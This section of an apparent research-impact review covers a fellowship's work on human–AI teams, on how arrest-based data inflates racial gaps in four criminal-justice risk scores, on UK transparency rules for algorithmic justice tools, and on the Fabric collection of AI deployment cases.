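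The timing of an AI's explanations may matter as much as their content. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human–AI teams, concludes that explanations work better when something specific calls for them, such as low confidence or a risky action, and that constant explanation gets in the way. This is more consistent with the group's work on selective help than with always displaying confidence scores.

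Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller also expected that overcoming people's aversion to algorithms would matter more in the long run than curbing their enthusiasm. As models improve, people do lose more by rejecting good advice. But *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, a later paper by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, including Weller and Bhatt, suggests that repeatedly seeing an AI get things right can itself cause loafing. If so, better models will make people less likely to catch the remaining errors, and in medicine a single missed error can be very serious.

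### Machines as thinking partners

In all of these experiments, someone else had already defined the problem and the possible answers. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI could do more, as a "thought partner" that helps people plan, learn, debate and create. Weller was one of four senior authors, and the paper acknowledges the fellowship's grant.

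Collins and colleagues set three requirements. The machine should understand the user's goals, beliefs and limits, the user should be able to understand the machine, and both should share an accurate picture of the world. The researchers doubted that training ever larger models on human text would reliably produce these qualities. They proposed instead to give the machine explicit models of the person and the task, which it would update by Bayesian inference. This method weighs each explanation by how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand.

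One example, WatChat, helps programmers who are surprised by what their code does. In some programming languages, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 because the computer drops the fraction. A beginner who asks why the answer isn't 3.5 probably thinks the computer keeps fractions, while one who asks why it isn't 4 probably thinks it rounds up. WatChat infers the likely misconception from the user's surprise in this way, and then explains that point. Another system, CLIPS, uses a language model as one component and infers from a cook's words and actions what they are trying to make.

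These examples show that the approach can work on narrow tasks, but the paper does not compare it with a general language model. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, which weakens the argument based on their failures at the time. The argument for modelling the user holds up better, because a system can know a lot about medicine and still misjudge what a particular doctor has overlooked. Collins and colleagues acknowledged that no medical system yet met their requirements.

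They also warned that thought partners could weaken people's critical thinking, and that people might credit humanlike machines with intentions the machines do not have. Their proposed safeguards include steps that make people think about a problem before accepting the machine's answer, and systems that send some questions to a person when a doctor is relying on the machine too much. These safeguards do less to address another danger they raised, that a company could use a detailed model of someone's beliefs to manipulate that person.

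## Criminal justice research, healthcare and policy advice

Nobody has a complete record of who committed which crimes, and the group's main study of criminal justice estimates how far this missing information distorts the scores that courts use. The group's experiments on human–machine teams did not have this problem, because the researchers knew the right answer for every photograph that volunteers labelled and every quiz question they answered.

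### Arrests and offences

A risk assessment instrument scores how likely a person is to be arrested or to offend again. Courts in most US states use these scores to help decide whom to release before trial and what sentences to give. Developers rely largely on arrest records to build and test the instruments, but an arrest depends on the police as well as on what the person did. A student who smokes cannabis in a private house is less likely to be arrested than one who smokes on a street that officers patrol every night.

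Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by group A but only one in ten by group B. If a person from each group commits ten offences, the first will have about two arrests and the second about one, so an instrument that counts arrests will score the first person higher. Comparing people with equal numbers of arrests won't reveal the problem. Two people with two arrests each would get equal scores, which would look fair, even though the person from group A might have committed ten offences and the person from group B twenty.

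In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, which acknowledges the fellowship's grant, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect for four scores in current use. They sampled 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, and calculated each person's scores from the published rules. Two of the scores belong to the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, and predict any new arrest and a new violent arrest. The other two are Virginia's pretrial instrument and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS). None of the four uses race as an input.

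The researchers first matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. They then estimated the offences missing from the records and matched people again on the larger totals.

To find the missing offences, they divided the number of arrests in each group by that group's arrest rate. The rates came from two national surveys. In one, people report their own drug use, drug selling and drink-driving. In the other, victims describe thefts, assaults, robberies and sexual offences, and say whether an arrest followed. The estimate for each group and type of crime was:

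unrecorded offences = λ × (arrests ÷ arrest rate) − arrests

The Texas data cover only people with an arrest record, and λ is the share of a group's offences that the researchers attributed to those people. If a group had 40 arrests and 5% of its offences led to arrest, it committed about 800 offences. With λ at 1, people in the data committed all 800, and 760 of those went unrecorded. With λ at 0.5, they committed 400, and 360 of those went unrecorded.

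A computer then distributed the unrecorded offences at random within each group, favouring people who already had arrests for the same crime. Each person's weight was the group's average number of unrecorded offences plus ω times that person's arrests. If the average was two and ω was 1, someone with two arrests had a weight of four and was twice as likely to be assigned each unrecorded offence as someone with none. This can't show what any individual did, but the comparison requires only realistic group totals.

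The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded those of matched White people, in percentage points of each instrument's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS, version 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

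The paper's abstract gives 11.0 as the top of the second range, slightly above the detailed result of 10.7. The Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1 points is about a third of a level, equivalent to moving roughly one Black person in three up a level.

The gap between Hispanic and White people changed much less, and after matching on estimated offences it was below one point on every score. This result is much less reliable because the survey of victims had too few Hispanic cases to estimate separate arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for White people instead.

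### How far to trust the estimates

The figures in the table assume that λ is 1, meaning that people with arrest records committed all the crime in their groups. That is too high, since some offenders never get arrested. Zilka and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with λ as low as 0.3 and with values estimated from data. The estimated values narrowed the gap between Black and White people slightly but did not close it. No public data exist for estimating ω, so the researchers also varied it from 1 to 10, and the gap remained.

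The arrest rates are a bigger uncertainty. They are national averages, and police in Harris County may behave differently. When the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled. They tried only larger disparities, reasoning that smaller ones would not increase the harm. That is a reasonable way to explore how bad the problem could be, but a sceptic would most want to see results for smaller disparities. The surveys also miss people in prison and depend on honest answers about crime.

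The OGRS result needs particular care because it comes from applying a British instrument to Texans using American arrest rates. The gap in England and Wales could be larger or smaller.

Matching also can't rule out real differences in risk. Two people with the same past offences may not be equally likely to offend in future, which could explain part of a gap in their scores. A developer can't settle this by checking the scores against later arrests, because those arrests depend on the same policing. The study makes a strong case that tests based only on arrests can miss racial bias, but a weaker case for any particular figure in the table.

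A higher score also does not always lead to a harsher decision. Zilka and colleagues cite research on judges in Virginia, where adopting a risk assessment instrument changed neither the incarceration rate nor, as far as the evidence showed, racial disparities in sentencing. Nobody knows how much attention the judges paid to the scores.

The researchers recommended giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest is likely to differ greatly between groups. They also wanted developers to test instruments against local policing patterns, and called for long-term studies that track both offending and arrests.

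### What the public can learn about UK tools

An outsider could recalculate these four scores because their makers publish the rules. Most commercial instruments are secret, and in the UK it can be hard to find out even which tools the authorities use. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) surveyed tools across the justice system in England and Wales, using official websites, news reports, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. The paper acknowledges the fellowship's grant, which supported Miri Zilka as well as Weller.

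They sorted the tools into data infrastructure (such as incident-logging systems), data analysis (such as maps of past crime) and risk prediction. They left out facial recognition and several other surveillance technologies. The examples below all predict or assess something about a place, a case or a person. Some may no longer be in use.

| Stage | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | iHotSpot, Metropolitan Police | Predict daily crime hotspots |
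| Investigation | Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, Kent Police | Predict whether investigating a minor assault or public order offence will succeed |
| Charging | Harm Assessment Risk Tool, Durham Constabulary | Identify medium-risk people for a four-month programme instead of prosecution |
| Sentencing | OGRS, probation service | Predict proven reoffending within one and two years |
| Prison | Digital categorisation service | Suggest a prisoner's security category |

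No complete list of tools existed, and Zilka, Sargeant and Weller did not claim to have made one. Police forces often tried tools and dropped them without publishing the results. Avon and Somerset Police said its analytics supported better decisions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the force measured this beyond asking staff if they were satisfied. They also found no clear account of how anyone checked the intelligence reports fed into the prison tool. A prisoner could therefore end up in a stricter category because of a false report that neither the prisoner nor the staff could easily challenge.

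Responsibility was just as unclear. Officers were supposed to question a tool's advice and local managers to check the tool for bias, and volunteers on ethics committees sometimes reviewed it before use. Often none of them had the data, skills or time to do this properly. The Metropolitan Police reported that suppliers withheld information as commercially confidential. The group's work on confidential audits could in principle ease this problem.

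The paper ends by proposing that a suitable body help agencies choose or build tools and make sure the tools are properly tested before use. It also proposes that agencies publish test results unless security prevents it, and let independent researchers examine the systems where possible. A House of Lords committee on justice and home affairs had already recommended an independent body and clearer standards in a report that the paper welcomes, so those recommendations can't be evidence of the paper's influence.

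The rules are now stricter for central government. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments and agencies that deal with the public to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people or interacts directly with the public. The requirement covers the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service, and applies to pilots as well as tools in full use. One of the policy's examples is a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee. Agencies can withhold details they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, and in rare cases can keep a tool's existence secret.

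Police forces have no such duty. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends the standard to public bodies outside central government but does not require them to follow it. The mandatory rules therefore cover the sentencing and prison tools in the table but not the patrol, investigation and charging tools. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request listed only two police records.

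The UK government is also planning a separate registry of police AI tools. According to its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the registry will list what each tool does, why a force uses it, what risks the force has identified and how the force reduces them. The government expects every chief constable to complete the registry and says it will act if they don't. PoliceAI, a national centre that opened on 10 June 2026, will run the registry. A first version was due by autumn, according to the news report *UK Home Office launches £75M 'PoliceAI' to capitalise on artificial intelligence*, but a search in December found no sign of it.

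PoliceAI will also test tools for police forces, much as Zilka, Sargeant and Weller proposed, but chief officers will still decide whether to use them. The government's account of the centre does not credit the paper. The Criminal Justice Alliance lists it among its members' work, which shows that people in the field know of it, but not that any official acted on it.

### Oversight in practice, and the work on healthcare

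The UK survey relied mainly on documents. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed people who build or run AI systems and drew a diagram of each system with them. The resulting public collection, Fabric, contains 20 cases. The paper acknowledges funding from the fellowship's grant and the European Union.

The researchers sorted the cases by how much a person could affect the final result. In four, the AI's output was final. In another four, it was final only under certain conditions, as when an insurer's system rejected a simple claim with high confidence and left other claims to an analyst. In five, a person had to approve the output, and in the remaining seven, a person did the main work with help from AI.

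All four fully automatic systems had to comply with regulations, the strictest kind of institutional oversight in the study, but this doesn't mean that somebody checks each result. One system films people over 65 doing exercises and produces a report on their physical risks. A physiotherapist checks the animated skeleton that the first model makes from the video, but nobody checks the report that a second model writes.

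Most interviewees could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, though many could name regulations or standards in their own industry. The sample can't show how common this is, because Jorgensen and colleagues found participants through personal networks and referrals. They also could not verify what participants told them, and did not test whether any form of oversight prevented mistakes. Eight of the 20 cases are health tools, and none comes from policing or prisons.

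Healthcare, the other area of application promised in 2020, has produced less work of this kind than criminal justice, where the group published at least five papers in 2022 and 2023, all with Zilka as an author. In 2022, during the fellowship, Isabel Chien, Weller and four colleagues reviewed fairness in machine learning for clinical trials, especially adaptive trials, which change as results come in. An adaptive trial might start giving most patients the drug that has worked best so far, which would be a mistake for older patients if nearly all the early volunteers were young. That year Weller also co-wrote a short article on evidence standards for AI health technologies with staff from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. The article contributed directly to policy work, as NICE extended its standards to cover more AI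 products that August, but it had many authors and NICE led the project. The comparison with criminal justice depends on what counts as healthcare work, since Weller also lists technical work with medical uses, such as a method for magnetic resonance imaging. His list has no journal or full conference paper with a criminal justice title after 2023.

### Policy and advisory roles

Weller was advising governments before he won the fellowship. In November 2018 he joined the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the UK government had set up to advise it on data and AI. On 27 November 2020, the day the government announced his award, the Centre published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, including those in policing. The review recommended requiring public bodies to disclose algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals.

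The Centre then helped develop the transparency standard that departments must now follow, which uses a similar test of "significant influence". None of Weller's other roles has a clearer connection to a UK rule now in force. But he was one of several board members, and the Centre had finished its review before the fellowship could have contributed. The government disbanded the board in September 2023.

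His work for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also began before the award. In March 2020 the agency appointed Weller and 23 other experts to draft a global agreement on the ethics of AI. Their draft was ready for governments by that September. UNESCO's 193 member states negotiated changes and adopted the final Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers fairness, transparency and human oversight, but it isn't legally binding. UNESCO has since developed a method for countries to assess their readiness to apply it.

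In January 2023 the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, and Weller served as a specialist adviser. Advisers help members with technical questions but don't decide what the committee recommends. In its report that December, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control over them, and lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The government replied in early 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. The group's research on when a machine should hand a decision to a person overlaps with this subject, but its experiments used everyday photographs and quizzes, and there is no documented link between them and the committee's conclusions.

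Weller has also joined the board of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in February 2025. He gives no date for the appointment, but he lists it above the Lords role in his news, so it is probably more recent. The appointment shows his standing in the field but is not evidence that the association has used the fellowship's research.

Weller's present position at the Alan Turing Institute is harder to confirm. In July 2026, his own page still described him as the Institute's head of Safe and Ethical AI and its former programme director for AI. The Fabric paper listed the Institute among his affiliations in 2025, which supports a continuing connection but not the job title. The title could be out of date, because the Institute has closed many projects since 2024 and shifted its focus towards defence and national security. A current staff record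 from the Institute would be needed to confirm it.
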